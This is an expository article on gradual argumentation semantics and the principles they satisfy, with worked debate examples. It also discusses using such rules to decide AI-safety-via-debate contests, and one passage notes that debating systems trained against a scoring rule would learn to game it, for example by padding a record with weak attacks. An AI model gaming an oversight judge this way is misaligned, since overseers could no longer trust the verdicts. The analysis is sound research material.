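# Axiomatic principles for gradual argumentation semantics, and which of them a debate verdict should satisfy

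## What a scoring rule for arguments does

A scoring rule for arguments takes a network of arguments that attack and support one another and gives each argument a number, its strength. Researchers in computational argumentation, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies such networks, call this kind of rule a gradual semantics. It is unrelated to the "proper scoring rules" of forecasting, which grade probability estimates against outcomes. Researchers have proposed many gradual semantics. *Aggregative Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Munro, Bloch and Lesot, 2026) tests 515 from a single family on one example. Researchers compare rules using principles, which are conditions that a rule may satisfy or violate. One such principle is that an argument with no attackers and no supporters should keep the score it started with.

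One proposal for supervising AI systems has two of them argue while a third party decides who was right. Computing that decision from a record of the arguments requires a scoring rule, and the choice of rule can change who wins.

### One small debate

Suppose that two AI systems disagree about whether a team should merge a software patch. The record of their debate holds four arguments.

| Argument | Content | Link | Base score |
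| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| c | The patch is safe to merge. | none (this is the claim) | 0.5 |
| s | The existing tests all pass. | supports c | 0.6 |
| a | The patch copies user input without checking its length. | attacks c | 0.8 |
| r | The function that calls the patch already rejects long input. | attacks a | 0.7 |

```
r --attacks--> a --attacks--> c <--supports-- s
```

One argument attacks another when it counts against it, and supports another when it counts for it. An argument's base score is its value before its attackers and supporters are taken into account. Papers write the base score as τ and also call it initial or intrinsic strength. The argument's strength, σ, is its value afterwards. Both usually lie between 0 and 1, and *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) treats a strength of 0 as total rejection and 1 as total acceptance.

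The arguments, links and base scores make up a debate graph, known in the literature as a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF). It consists of a finite set A of arguments, an attack relation and a support relation on A that have no pair in common, and a function τ that gives each argument a base score in [0, 1]. A scoring rule is a function that takes a debate graph and returns a strength σ(a) for every argument a in it. The verdict is the strength of the claim, σ(c), or an accept-or-reject decision based on it.

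Nothing attacks or supports r and s, so the usual rules leave them at 0.7 and 0.6. The next step is to score a, which starts at 0.8 and is lowered by r, and the last is to score c. The rules differ in how much they lower a and in how they weigh its reduced score against that of s. Munro and colleagues give the formulas of two common rules, DF-QuAD (short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate) and the Euler-based rule. DF-QuAD lowers a to 0.24 and gives the claim c a final score of 0.68, while the Euler-based rule lowers a only to 0.74 and gives c a final score of 0.48. A team that merges whenever σ(c) exceeds one half would therefore merge the patch under DF-QuAD but not under the Euler-based rule, even though the arguments and base scores are the same.

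Working from the outside in requires a graph without loops. When arguments attack each other in a circle, each one's strength depends on the others, and the numbers are not guaranteed to settle. Munro and colleagues note that most applications use loop-free graphs for this reason. A debate in which every statement answers an earlier one has no loops.

The literature has no single answer for where the 0.8 for a comes from. Munro and colleagues collect three readings of the base score: Rago and Toni (2017) tie it to the number of positive votes an argument has received in an online debate, da Costa Pereira and colleagues (2011) to prior confidence in the source, and Potyka (2021), who uses debate graphs to model neural networks, to the bias of a neuron. Amgoud and Ben-Naim (2016), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Acceptability Semantics*, mention the certainty of the argument's premises and the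 importance of the value it promotes. A weight can be calculated from the premises. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex (2011), in *Graduality in Argumentation*, recount an example in which two premises of probability 0.8 and a certain inference give an argument the weight 0.8 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.64. Systems built on language models tend to use a model's rating. *MArgE* (2025), a method for checking claims with several models, uses an evaluator model to rate each argument. It also describes an earlier system, ArgLLM, in which the same model writes and rates the arguments.

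If a base score of 0 means that the premises are certainly false, no amount of support should raise the argument's score, but if it means that nobody has voted yet, support should raise it. A defence of a principle that assumes the first meaning therefore does not carry over to the second.

### Dung's extensions, and why people wanted grades

The older approach has no scores. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, treated arguments as points in a graph linked only by attacks, and asked which sets of arguments a rational agent could accept together. Dung called a set admissible if it is conflict-free, meaning that no member attacks another, and defends its members, meaning that any argument that attacks a member is itself attacked by a member. Rules that pick out sets in this way are called extension semantics, and the sets are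 called extensions. A preferred extension is an admissible set that cannot grow and stay admissible. A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. Every graph has exactly one grounded extension, which is built by starting with the unattacked arguments and repeatedly adding the arguments that the set defends. If a graph contains only two arguments and they attack each other, each forms a preferred extension on its own and the grounded extension is empty. Dung summarized the approach informally with the old saying that the last word wins. In the patch debate (without s, since Dung's graphs have no supports), r is the last word, so r is in, a is out and c is in.

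On this account, c has the same status it would have had if nobody had mentioned the length check. Amgoud and Ben-Naim (2013), in *Ranking-based Semantics for Argumentation Frameworks*, accepted that result for reasoning from inconsistent information, where an attack is a contradiction and one contradiction is enough to defeat an argument. For decision-making they thought it too drastic. In one of their examples, a doctor recommends surgery because the patient has cancer, and another replies that, statistically, surgery is unlikely to help. The reply weakens the case for surgery without destroying it, and the first doctor may still reasonably operate. In another, a seller praises a Peugeot for its power. The buyer then hears that the engines break down early, that the airbags are unreliable and that spare parts are expensive, and trusts the seller a little less each time. Airbags have little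 to do with power, but the example still shows how attacks can accumulate. Dung's semantics cannot represent this accumulation, because the first successful attack already removes its target.

### Conditions first, rules second

Besnard and Hunter (2000), in *Towards a Logic-Based Theory of Argumentation*, had made the related complaint that most frameworks checked only whether arguments for and against a conclusion existed, not how many there were. Later papers credit the categoriser, an early graded rule for attacks only, to their longer version, *A logic-based theory of deductive arguments* (2001). An unattacked argument gets 1, and any other gets 1 divided by the sum of 1 and its attackers' values. If r attacks a and a attacks the claim c, then r gets 1, a gets 1/2 and c gets 2/3, so r's attack on a only partly restores c.

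In a paper that first appeared in 2005, Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex found that the categoriser and an earlier scheme, which labelled arguments accepted, rejected or undecided, were both compositions of two functions. The first, now called the aggregation function, combines the values of an argument's attackers into a single value for the attack. The second, now called the influence function, uses that value to calculate the value of the argument under attack. DF-QuAD and the Euler-based rule have the same structure, but they also account for supporters and take the base score as an input.

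Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex derived four principles that every rule of this form obeys. An argument has the top value if it has no attackers, and less than the top value if it has attackers but no defenders. Its value depends only on the values of its direct attackers. A stronger attack never raises the argument's value. Adding an attacker never weakens the attack.

Those principles summarised existing rules, and the same paper contains a second approach that ranks some arguments differently. For example, one argument may have two attackers, one of which is itself attacked, while another has a single attacker and no defender. Judged by direct attackers, the argument with one attacker ranks higher. The second approach considers whole chains of attack and defence, and it ranks the argument with two attackers higher because that argument has a defender. Both rankings are defensible, and studying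 the example further does not settle which is right.

The 2013 paper by Amgoud and Ben-Naim reversed the order of work by starting with nine postulates, proving which of them imply or exclude others, and then constructing two ways of ranking arguments that satisfy most of them. Their 2016 paper sets out fifteen axioms for numerical scores, which cover the general rationality of a rule, the effect of an attack, and the factors that make an attack worse. It then checks Dung's semantics and the categoriser against these axioms. It assumes that only attacks exist and that every argument has a base score of 1, so its results do not transfer automatically to a graph like the patch debate. In 2018, the same two researchers published twelve principles that cover supports and unequal base scores.

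van der Torre and Vesic (2017), in *The Principle-Based Approach to Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, compare the method with the theory of voting, where Kenneth Arrow introduced it. Countries and committees use many voting rules and no single one is obviously best, so theorists define the general type of function that counts as a voting rule, state principles as constraints on such functions, and work out which principles imply one another, which clash, and which sets pin down a unique rule. This helps with choosing a rule and also with finding rules that nobody has written down yet. It does not say which principles to want. For the mathematics, van der Torre and Vesic remark, it may matter little whether a principle is desirable at all.

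The principles differ in how binding they are, and a few look compulsory for any sensible rule. Relabelling the arguments should not change their strengths, and an unconnected debate about vaccines in the same file should not change the verdict on the patch. Amgoud and Ben-Naim include both conditions among their axioms of rationality.

Other principles are clearly optional, and the best evidence that a principle is optional is a proof that it is incompatible with another attractive one. No rule can satisfy both the principle that an attacker at full strength always reduces its target to 0 and the principle that no attack ever does. The 2016 paper describes the first as sensible for default reasoning, where a specific rule may overturn a general one, and the second as sensible for dialogue. Without the first, the remaining fourteen axioms are compatible. The paper concludes that no semantics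 suits every application. In the 2013 paper, always ranking by the number of attackers is incompatible with always ranking by their quality.

A middle group of principles binds only those who have accepted a starting assumption. The 2013 paper calls it mandatory that an argument rank lower when its attackers are more numerous or more acceptable, but this assumes that every additional attack should count. Someone who thinks that one good objection settles a question has no reason to accept the condition.

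### Where a formula could enter an AI debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to check directly. Two systems see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge, told for example to favour the side that said the most useful true thing, then reads the exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, and each system learns to maximise its chance of winning. After training, a system can give its answer without a debate.

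The judge may be much weaker than the debaters. Debate is supposed to work anyway because lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues call an empirical claim. In their example, two debaters argue about where someone should go on holiday. The one who proposes Alaska points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the one who proposes Bali answers that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge need not have thought of passports. In their one experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, and two agents competed over which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. That is encouraging for a toy problem, though debaters who use sentences can make false statements, which was impossible with pixels. *Rational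 Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) lists several of the further versions of debate that Irving and others have since published.

In the original protocol, a judge decides the debate without base scores or a formula that adds up attacks and supports. To save human time, Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and using it to decide most debates, but such a model imitates the judge and need not represent the arguments as a graph. The closest their paper comes to a mechanical verdict is an analogy with Go, where a novice can tell which of two experts won by counting the score under the game's rules. Arguments in ordinary language have no such rules, and a scoring rule would be an attempt to supply some.

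To use a scoring rule, somebody must first turn the transcript into a debate graph by splitting it into arguments, marking each link as an attack or a support, and assigning base scores. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) automates much of this. For each selected speaker in a debate, a language model reads what the speaker said, writes an argument from their point of view, and labels it as supporting or attacking the claim. DF-QuAD or a variant of it then computes the result. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) also uses DF-QuAD, on parliamentary debates. Such a pipeline still involves a good deal of judging, since whoever gives the missing length check a base score of 0.8 has already formed an opinion of it. The output also has no fixed meaning. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025), which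 uses the related rule QuAD, describes an argument's final score as its persuasiveness or acceptability, whereas the judge in the original protocol is supposed to reward truth and usefulness.

The form of the record also matters. In the debate that Irving and colleagues describe, the players follow a single line of argument, and a player who switches to a new line loses. The graph of such a debate may be just a chain of attacks. On a chain, the verdict under Dung's semantics depends only on whether the number of arguments is odd or even, so whoever speaks last wins, regardless of content. The categoriser gives less extreme scores. The claim gets 0.5 on a chain of two arguments, 0.67 on three and 0.6 on four, and its score approaches about 0.618 as the chain grows. But content still has no effect unless the arguments have base scores that reflect it. Principles about the number of attackers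 begin to matter once the record branches, for example when someone merges several debates about the same claim.

If DF-QuAD's output decided who won a debate, debating systems would train against it and learn whatever raises that output. Members of parliament did not train this way. If a rule lets a debater gain by adding ten weak attacks, training rewards the debater for adding them.

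## Seven scoring rules and what each gives on the same debate

DF-QuAD and the Euler-based rule give different results for the patch. Splitting each rule into two steps and running several rules on one small graph helps show where such a difference begins. Of the seven rules below, the weighted h-categoriser, the max-based rule and the card-based rule accept only attacks. The other four, DF-QuAD, the quadratic energy rule, the Euler-based rule and the MLP-based rule, also accept supports, which most debate records will contain.

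### Aggregation, then influence

Mossakowski and Neuhaus (2018), in *Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs*, call a rule modular if it keeps aggregation (α) separate from influence (ι), the split that Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex had found in rules for attacks only:

```
σ(x) = ι( α(x), τ(x) )
```

The aggregate α(x) is a single number that combines all of an argument's attackers and supporters. It is positive when support outweighs attack and negative when the reverse is true. Mossakowski and Neuhaus require that an argument with an aggregate of 0 keep its base score, and that a larger aggregate give a larger strength, except for arguments already at the end of the scale. The sign of the aggregate therefore determines whether an argument gains or loses strength, and the base score affects only the size of the change.

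Mossakowski and Neuhaus describe a non-modular rule that aggregates attackers and supporters separately, then combines both results with the base score in a single function. Under such a rule, the same replies could raise a weak claim's score and lower a strong claim's score. QuAD, the predecessor of DF-QuAD, does this, as an example below shows.

The modular design is useful because its parts are interchangeable. Mossakowski and Neuhaus list five aggregation functions and five influence functions for graphs with supports, and they prove that all 25 pairs have the properties they regard as essential. If two rules disagree, an auditor can locate the cause by swapping one part at a time.

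### A debate about jobs

*Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) compares scoring rules on a debate with four arguments.

| Argument | Content | Link | Base score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| g | AI's effect on employment is uncertain: it may replace some tasks and create roles nobody can predict yet. | none (this is the claim) | 0.5 |
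| a₁ | Automation will inevitably cause massive job losses, especially in manufacturing and administration. | attacks g | 0.9 |
| s₁ | Earlier technological shifts sometimes led to new kinds of work, though AI may differ. | supports g | 0.1 |
| s₂ | Some long-term studies suggest that technology complements human labour, perhaps modestly and slowly. | supports g | 0.2 |

The base scores are illustrative assumptions. Nothing attacks or supports a₁, s₁ or s₂, so all seven rules leave them at their base scores. The rules can therefore differ only in the score they give g, which takes one application of each formula to compute.

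### Rules for attacks only

Amgoud, Ben-Naim and colleagues (2017), in *Acceptability Semantics for Weighted Argumentation Frameworks*, introduced all three of the attack-only rules. Each divides the base score by 1 plus a penalty P, and they differ only in how they calculate the penalty:

```
σ(x) = τ(x) / (1 + P(x))

weighted h-categoriser:  P(x) = sum of the strengths of x's attackers
weighted max-based:      P(x) = strength of x's strongest attacker
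weighted card-based:     P(x) = number of x's founded attackers
                                + average strength of those attackers
```

A founded attacker is one whose base score is above 0. An argument with no founded attackers has a penalty of 0 and keeps its base score.

The weighted h-categoriser extends Besnard and Hunter's categoriser, which had no base scores and covered only graphs without loops. When every base score is 1, its formula reduces to theirs. Each attacker adds its strength to the penalty, so several weak attackers can lower an argument's score as much as one strong attacker.

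The max-based rule counts only the strongest attacker, so a debater who has made one good objection gains nothing by adding weaker ones. An attacker's strength is at most 1, so the penalty is also at most 1, and an attacked argument keeps at least half of its base score.

The card-based rule ("card" is short for cardinality) ranks arguments by their number of attackers and uses the attackers' average strength only to break ties. The average is above 0 and at most 1, so it cannot outweigh a difference of one attacker. Two weak objections therefore lower an argument's score more than one strong objection does.

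Applying these rules to the employment debate requires deleting s₁ and s₂. The weighted h-categoriser and the max-based rule then both give g a score of 0.5 / 1.9 = 0.26, because the sum and the maximum are the same when there is only one attacker. The card-based rule gives 0.5 / (1 + 1 + 0.9) = 0.17. Adding a second attack on g, of strength 0.3, lowers the score to 0.5 / 2.2 = 0.23 under the weighted h-categoriser and leaves it at 0.26 under the max-based rule. Under the card-based rule, the number of attackers rises to 2 and their average strength falls to 0.6, so the score drops to 0.5 / (1 + 2 + 0.6) = 0.14.

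Deleting the supporters removes one side's evidence from the record. The weighted h-categoriser has a natural extension that keeps them, which subtracts the attackers' strengths from the supporters' and uses the same fraction when the result is negative. Mossakowski and Neuhaus include this version, and it gives 0.5 / 1.6 = 0.31 for g. The card-based rule is harder to extend. When they let supporters count positively in its formula, adding an attack or support does not always move the aggregate in the right direction, and they restrict it to graphs with one kind of link.

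### Rules for attacks and supports

#### DF-QuAD and its predecessor

Antonio Rago, Francesca Toni and two colleagues published DF-QuAD in 2016. It first combines the attackers into a single attack A and the supporters into a single support S, using the same formula for both:

```
A = 1 − product of (1 − σ(b)) over all attackers b of x
S = 1 − product of (1 − σ(b)) over all supporters b of x
α(x) = S − A

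σ(x) = τ(x) · (1 + α(x))              if α(x) ≤ 0
σ(x) = τ(x) + (1 − τ(x)) · α(x)       if α(x) > 0
```

If the strengths were probabilities of independent events, A would be the probability that at least one of the attacks occurs. The rule does not require this interpretation, but it explains why each extra attacker closes part of the remaining gap between A and 1, and why A never exceeds 1. The influence function then moves the argument's strength from its base score toward 0 or 1 by a fraction |α| of the distance.

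In the employment debate, A is 0.9 and S is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28, so the aggregate is −0.62. The claim's score falls 62% of the way from 0.5 to 0, which puts it at 0.19.

QuAD, which Pietro Baroni and colleagues published in 2015 for comparing design alternatives, multiplies in the same way but combines attackers and supporters differently. When an argument has both, QuAD calculates its strength with the attackers alone and with the supporters alone, then averages the two results. For g, the attacker alone gives 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, the supporters alone give 1 − 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.64, and the average is 0.345. When an argument has only attackers or only supporters, QuAD and DF-QuAD give the same result. *Evaluation of arguments in weighted bipolar graphs* (Amgoud and Ben-Naim, 2018) sets out both definitions.

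QuAD's averaging can make a score jump when a very weak argument is added. Suppose a₁ is the only reply to g, so QuAD gives g 0.05. If somebody adds a supporter of strength 0.01, QuAD switches to the average of 0.05 and 0.505, and g rises to 0.28. DF-QuAD gives 0.055 in that case. The "DF" stands for "discontinuity-free" because the rule removes such jumps.

The other consequence is that, under QuAD, the same attackers and supporters can raise or lower an argument's strength depending on its base score, which modular rules exclude. Amgoud and Ben-Naim consider an argument with attackers of strength 0.8 and 0.9 and one supporter of strength 0.8. QuAD raises it to 0.42 if its base score is 0.2, but lowers it to 0.48 if its base score is 0.7. They call this behaviour irrational. By their definition of DF-QuAD, the argument falls in both cases, to 0.16 and 0.57. The two names are easy to confuse,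 so anyone comparing published results should check which rule each system uses. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, for example, uses QuAD.

#### Quadratic energy

The quadratic energy rule, the Euler-based rule and the MLP-based rule share a simpler aggregation function, which adds up the supporters and subtracts the attackers:

```
α(x) = sum of supporters' strengths − sum of attackers' strengths
```

For g, this is 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.6. This sum has no upper or lower limit, unlike the aggregate in DF-QuAD, so the influence function has to keep the result between 0 and 1.

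Nico Potyka introduced the quadratic energy rule in 2018. Its original form describes strengths that change continuously over time until they settle. On a graph without loops, the resting values come from a direct formula:

```
E = α(x)² / (1 + α(x)²)

σ(x) = τ(x) · (1 − E)              if α(x) ≤ 0
σ(x) = τ(x) + (1 − τ(x)) · E       if α(x) > 0
```

As in DF-QuAD, the argument's score moves a fraction of the distance to 0 or 1, but here the fraction is E. With α = −0.6, E is 0.36 / 1.36 = 0.26, and g's final score is 0.37.

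Squaring makes quadratic energy barely respond to a small imbalance but respond strongly to a large one. If the aggregate for g were −0.1, quadratic energy would leave g at 0.495, while the Euler-based and MLP-based rules would give 0.484 and 0.475. Two unanswered attackers of full strength produce an aggregate of −2, where quadratic energy moves g the furthest of the three, to 0.10. So no ranking of the rules from mild to harsh holds for every debate.

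#### The Euler-based rule

The Euler-based rule also comes from Amgoud and Ben-Naim, who wanted one rule that satisfied all of their principles for graphs with supports. It uses the constant e (about 2.718):

```
σ(x) = 1 − (1 − τ(x)²) / (1 + τ(x) · e^α(x))
```

When α = 0, the fraction in the formula simplifies to 1 − τ(x), so the strength equals the base score. As support grows without limit, the fraction shrinks to 0 and the strength approaches 1. As attack grows without limit, the strength approaches τ(x)², so a claim that starts at 0.5 can never fall below 0.25, however many attackers it has. For g, the strength is 1 − 0.75 / (1 + 0.5 × 0.549) = 0.41.

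Checking an implementation against the literature can mislead, because published versions of the formula differ. In their 2018 article, Amgoud and Ben-Naim use 2 in place of e and call the rule exponent-based. That version gives 0.44 for g. Alfano and colleagues cite the 2018 article but print the formula with e, as do Mossakowski and Neuhaus.

#### The MLP-based rule

The remaining rule was not designed for debates at all. Potyka (2020), in *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*, noticed that a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a standard kind of neural network, already computes something very like an argument's strength. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function. If that function is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), the output lies between 0 and 1. Potyka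 treats neurons as arguments, positive weights as supports and negative weights as attacks. The base score takes the place of the bias, after a conversion to the logarithm of the odds:

```
σ(x) = logistic( ln( τ(x) / (1 − τ(x)) ) + α(x) )
```

An argument with base score τ starts at odds of τ to 1 − τ, and the rule multiplies those odds by e^α. The claim g starts at even odds, so multiplying by e^−0.6 = 0.549 gives odds of 0.549 to 1, which is a strength of 0.549 / 1.549 = 0.35. The formula is undefined at base scores of 0 and 1. Potyka uses limits to define these cases, so an argument that starts at either extreme stays there.

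The version above gives every link a weight of 1 or −1, as Alfano and colleagues do. Potyka allows any weight, and with weights of 2 and −2, g falls to 0.23. A system's documentation therefore has to include the weights for others to reproduce its verdicts.

### Four verdicts, one misprint

The table collects the results for the employment debate and adds those for the patch debate, where r attacks a, a attacks the claim c, and s supports c with strength 0.6.

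| Rule | Aggregate at g | Strength of g | Strength of a | Strength of c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DF-QuAD | −0.62 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| Quadratic energy | −0.60 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.502 |
| MLP-based | −0.60 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Euler-based | −0.60 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Alfano and colleagues report the same values for g under DF-QuAD, quadratic energy and the Euler-based rule, but they print 0.62 for the MLP-based rule, where their own formula gives 0.354. The base score of 0.5 contributes ln(1) = 0, so the strength is the logistic function of −0.6, or 1 / (1 + e^0.6). A sign error would give 0.65, not 0.62. The logistic function of 0.5 is 0.62, and DF-QuAD's aggregate also has magnitude 0.62. Either might explain the printed figure, but that is a guess.

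The error matters because the example is supposed to show that existing rules can reach opposite results, but all four lower the claim. A reader can reject 0.62 without recalculating it, because the MLP-based rule has the same aggregate, −0.6, as quadratic energy and the Euler-based rule, and a negative aggregate lowers the claim under all three.

The general point still holds for a slightly different debate, where the rules disagree because of their aggregation functions. If s₁ and s₂ each had strength 0.5, their sum would be 1.0, which exceeds the attacker's 0.9. The rules that add would then raise g a little, to between 0.50 and 0.53. DF-QuAD would combine the two supporters into a support of only 0.75 and lower g to 0.43.

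In the original employment debate, the aggregates of −0.62 and −0.60 are nearly equal, yet the strengths range from 0.19 to 0.41. Putting the sum of −0.60 through DF-QuAD's influence function gives 0.20, so changing the aggregation function accounts for almost none of the gap. Changing the influence function has a much larger effect. *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* (Kampik, Potyka and colleagues, 2024) includes a variant that keeps DF-QuAD's aggregation function but moves the argument by |α| / (1 + |α|) of the distance instead of |α|, which gives 0.31. DF-QuAD therefore differs from the other rules on this debate mostly in how far it lets a given balance of replies move a claim.

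The patch debate has one more layer, and there the difference in influence changes the verdict. The claim c has one attacker, a, and one supporter, s, so it gains if s is stronger than a and loses if a is stronger than s. Under all four rules s has strength 0.6, but the amount by which the reply r weakens the objection a varies. Under DF-QuAD and quadratic energy, a drops below 0.6 and c ends above one half. Under the MLP-based and Euler-based rules, a stays above 0.6 and c ends below one half. With a threshold of one half, the patch is merged under the first two rules and rejected under the other two, though under quadratic energy the margin is 0.002.

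### One pass from the leaves

If a graph has no loops, we can calculate every argument's strength in a single pass, starting with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports. Kampik and colleagues note that the time this takes grows only in proportion to the size of the graph.

Many papers define the same strengths by starting every argument at its base score and updating all arguments together in repeated rounds. Mossakowski and Neuhaus prove that for well-behaved modular rules the strengths settle whenever the graph has no loops, because an argument stops changing after as many rounds as there are links in the longest path leading to it. Stopping early can give the wrong verdict. In the patch debate, DF-QuAD needs two rounds. After the first, c still reflects the base score of a and stands at 0.40, which would reject the patch. The second round raises c to 0.68.

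On graphs with loops, the updates may never settle under any of the four rules with supports, so a unique result is not guaranteed.

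## Which facts a score may depend on

The four rules for attacks and supports use an argument's base score and the strengths of its direct attackers and supporters. The rules do not use the speaker's name, the other debates in the file, the arguments that the argument attacks, or how an attacker got its strength. Seven principles state these restrictions separately. Amgoud and colleagues defined six for weighted graphs with attacks only, and Amgoud and Ben-Naim extended those six to supports in 2018. The seventh, locality, dates from 2025.

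### Names, neighbours and arrows

Anonymity requires that if two graphs differ only in the names of their arguments, corresponding arguments have equal strengths. For example, if x, with base score 0.8, attacks y, with base score 0.5, then swapping their labels must not change either argument's strength, as long as each keeps its base score and its place in the graph. A rule that broke ties alphabetically would violate anonymity. A speaker's reputation can still affect an argument's strength if the base score takes it into account.

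Independence requires that adding an unconnected graph to an existing one leave every strength in the existing one unchanged. Suppose a rule rescales its results so that the strongest argument always gets 1. If the strongest argument, x, has strength 0.5 before rescaling, the rule raises it to 1. Adding an unconnected argument z with strength 1 before rescaling brings x down to 0.5, so the rule violates independence.

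Directionality requires that influence run only along the arrows. If somebody adds a link from a to b, only b and the arguments reachable from b through a chain of links may change in strength. For example, when x attacks y, x must have the same strength as it would if it attacked nothing. A rule that raised x's strength because its target was strong would violate directionality, but it could still satisfy independence, because x and y are connected.

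*Axiomatic Characterisations of Argumentation Semantics* (Amgoud, 2025) added locality, which requires an argument's strength to stay the same if we delete everything except that argument and the arguments that lead to it through a chain of links. For example, if r attacks a, and a attacks another argument q, then deleting q must not change a's strength. Locality lets an auditor who cares about one claim cut a long transcript down to the part that leads to that claim.

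Amgoud proves that locality implies independence, and that independence and directionality together imply locality. The first holds because adding an unconnected graph does not change the part that leads to a given argument. For the second, let x be an argument and consider the part of the graph that leads to it. No link enters this part from outside, since the argument at the start of such a link would also lead to x. Links may leave the part, but their targets cannot reach x, so by directionality we can delete those links one at a time without changing x's strength. The rest of the graph is then unconnected to this part, so by independence we can delete it too.

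Amgoud remarks that directionality does not follow from locality in general, and proves that it does for a restricted class of rules. The restriction seems unnecessary. If argument b cannot reach argument x, a new link into b is outside the part of the graph that leads to x, so under locality it cannot affect x's score. By the published definitions, locality is independence and directionality combined.

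### Equal inputs, equal strengths

Under Equivalence, two arguments in the same graph must be equally strong if they have equal base scores and we can pair the attackers of one with the attackers of the other, and likewise their supporters, so that the members of each pair are equally strong. In the simplest case, a and b have the same base score and x attacks both, so a and b must be equally strong.

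The principle also applies when the attackers differ. Suppose a and b both start at 0.5. The only attacker of a is x, which is unattacked and has strength 0.6. The only attacker of b is y, which starts at 0.8 and is attacked by an argument of strength 0.25. Under DF-QuAD, y falls to 0.6, and a and b both end at 0.2. Under equivalence, it doesn't matter that y has survived an objection while x has never faced one.

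Stability requires an argument with no attackers or supporters to keep its base score, as r and s do in the patch debate. Papers on attack-only graphs call this principle maximality. Amgoud and colleagues point out that the Iterative Schema of Gabbay and Rodrigues (2015) violates it. Given a single unattacked argument with a base score of 0, which means the argument is worthless, the Iterative Schema accepts it.

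Neutrality requires attackers and supporters of strength 0 to have no effect. If a and b have the same base score, and b has the same attackers as a, plus another of strength 0, then a and b must have the same strength. A rule that averaged the attackers' strengths would violate neutrality, since adding an attacker of strength 0 to one of strength 0.8 would halve the attack to 0.4. Neutrality matters more when arguments reach 0 easily. Among the four rules for attacks and supports, only DF-QuAD lets an attack reduce an argument with a positive base score to strength 0, and only if the attacker has strength 1.

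Amgoud and colleagues show that independence, directionality, neutrality and stability together imply that an argument keeps its base score if all of its attackers have strength 0. An objection that a debater has completely refuted therefore does not affect the score of the claim it attacks.

### What equivalence says about the formula

Amgoud's main theorem connects equivalence with the two-step structure of the usual rules. It concerns graphs with attacks only, and rules of this form:

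```
σ(a) = f( τ(a), g( σ(b₁), …, σ(bₙ) ) )

b₁, …, bₙ:  the direct attackers of a
g:          aggregation function
f:          influence function
```

The function g takes a list of strengths and returns a value on some ordered scale. It returns the lowest value, e, when there are no attackers. By the theorem, a rule satisfies equivalence exactly when it is generated by some pair (f, g) in which g does not depend on the order of the attackers.

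One half is easy because, under any rule of this form, two arguments with equal base scores and equally strong attackers give f and g the same inputs and so get the same output.

For the other half, suppose a rule satisfies equivalence. Let g return the list of attackers' strengths, sorted by size, and let f(x, list) be the strength the rule gives to an argument with base score x whose attackers have the strengths in that list. This definition works only if the rule gives every such argument the same strength. Equivalence guarantees that for two arguments in the same graph. If they are in different graphs, we can rename arguments where the names overlap, put the graphs side by side, and apply equivalence to the combined graph.

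Combining the graphs in this way requires anonymity and independence. The theorem as worded omits these assumptions and is false without them. For example, a rule could give every argument its base score when the graph has an even number of arguments, and half its base score when the number is odd. This rule satisfies equivalence within any one graph, but no single f can generate it, because an unattacked argument with base score 1 gets 1 in some graphs and 0.5 in others. The omission matters little in practice, since ordinary scoring rules satisfy both assumptions.

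The theorem does not ensure that f and g are sensible. A rule could satisfy equivalence even if it made attacks strengthen their targets. Other principles restrict f and g further, and Amgoud matches them as follows.

| Principle | Condition on f and g | Relation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stability | f(x, e) = x | exactly when |
| Resilience: a positive base score never ends at 0 | f(x, y) > 0 whenever x > 0 | exactly when |
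| Proportionality: with the same attackers, a higher base score never gives a lower strength | f never falls as x rises | exactly when |
| Strong proportionality: it gives a higher strength, unless that strength is 0 | f rises strictly with x wherever f is above 0 | exactly when |
| Anonymity, locality, independence, directionality | the equations have exactly one solution on every graph | sufficient |
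| Neutrality | adding a 0 to the list does not change g | sufficient |
| Weakening: a living attacker takes its target below the base score | the conditions for stability and neutrality; f falls strictly as the attack grows, if x > 0; g rises strictly with each strength | sufficient |
| Reinforcement: a stronger attacker does more damage | f falls strictly as the attack grows, if x > 0; g rises strictly with each strength | sufficient |
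| Counting: each extra living attacker does more damage | the conditions for reinforcement and neutrality | sufficient |

The table corrects two of Amgoud's conditions at the ends of the scale. Amgoud's version of the condition for strong proportionality has no exception for strengths of 0, yet DF-QuAD satisfies the principle even though it gives 0 to every argument with an attacker of strength 1, whatever the argument's base score. Amgoud's version of the condition on attacks has no exception for arguments with base score 0, whose strength cannot fall any further.

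The requirement of a single solution matters only when a graph has loops, because on a loop-free graph the single pass from the leaves produces the only solution. Amgoud's example is the trust-based rule of da Costa Pereira and colleagues, which gives an argument the smaller of its base score and 1 minus the strength of its strongest attacker. If two arguments with base score 1 attack each other, any two strengths that add up to 1 solve the equations, so a program could satisfy them by giving 1 to whichever argument comes first in the alphabet and 0 to the other.

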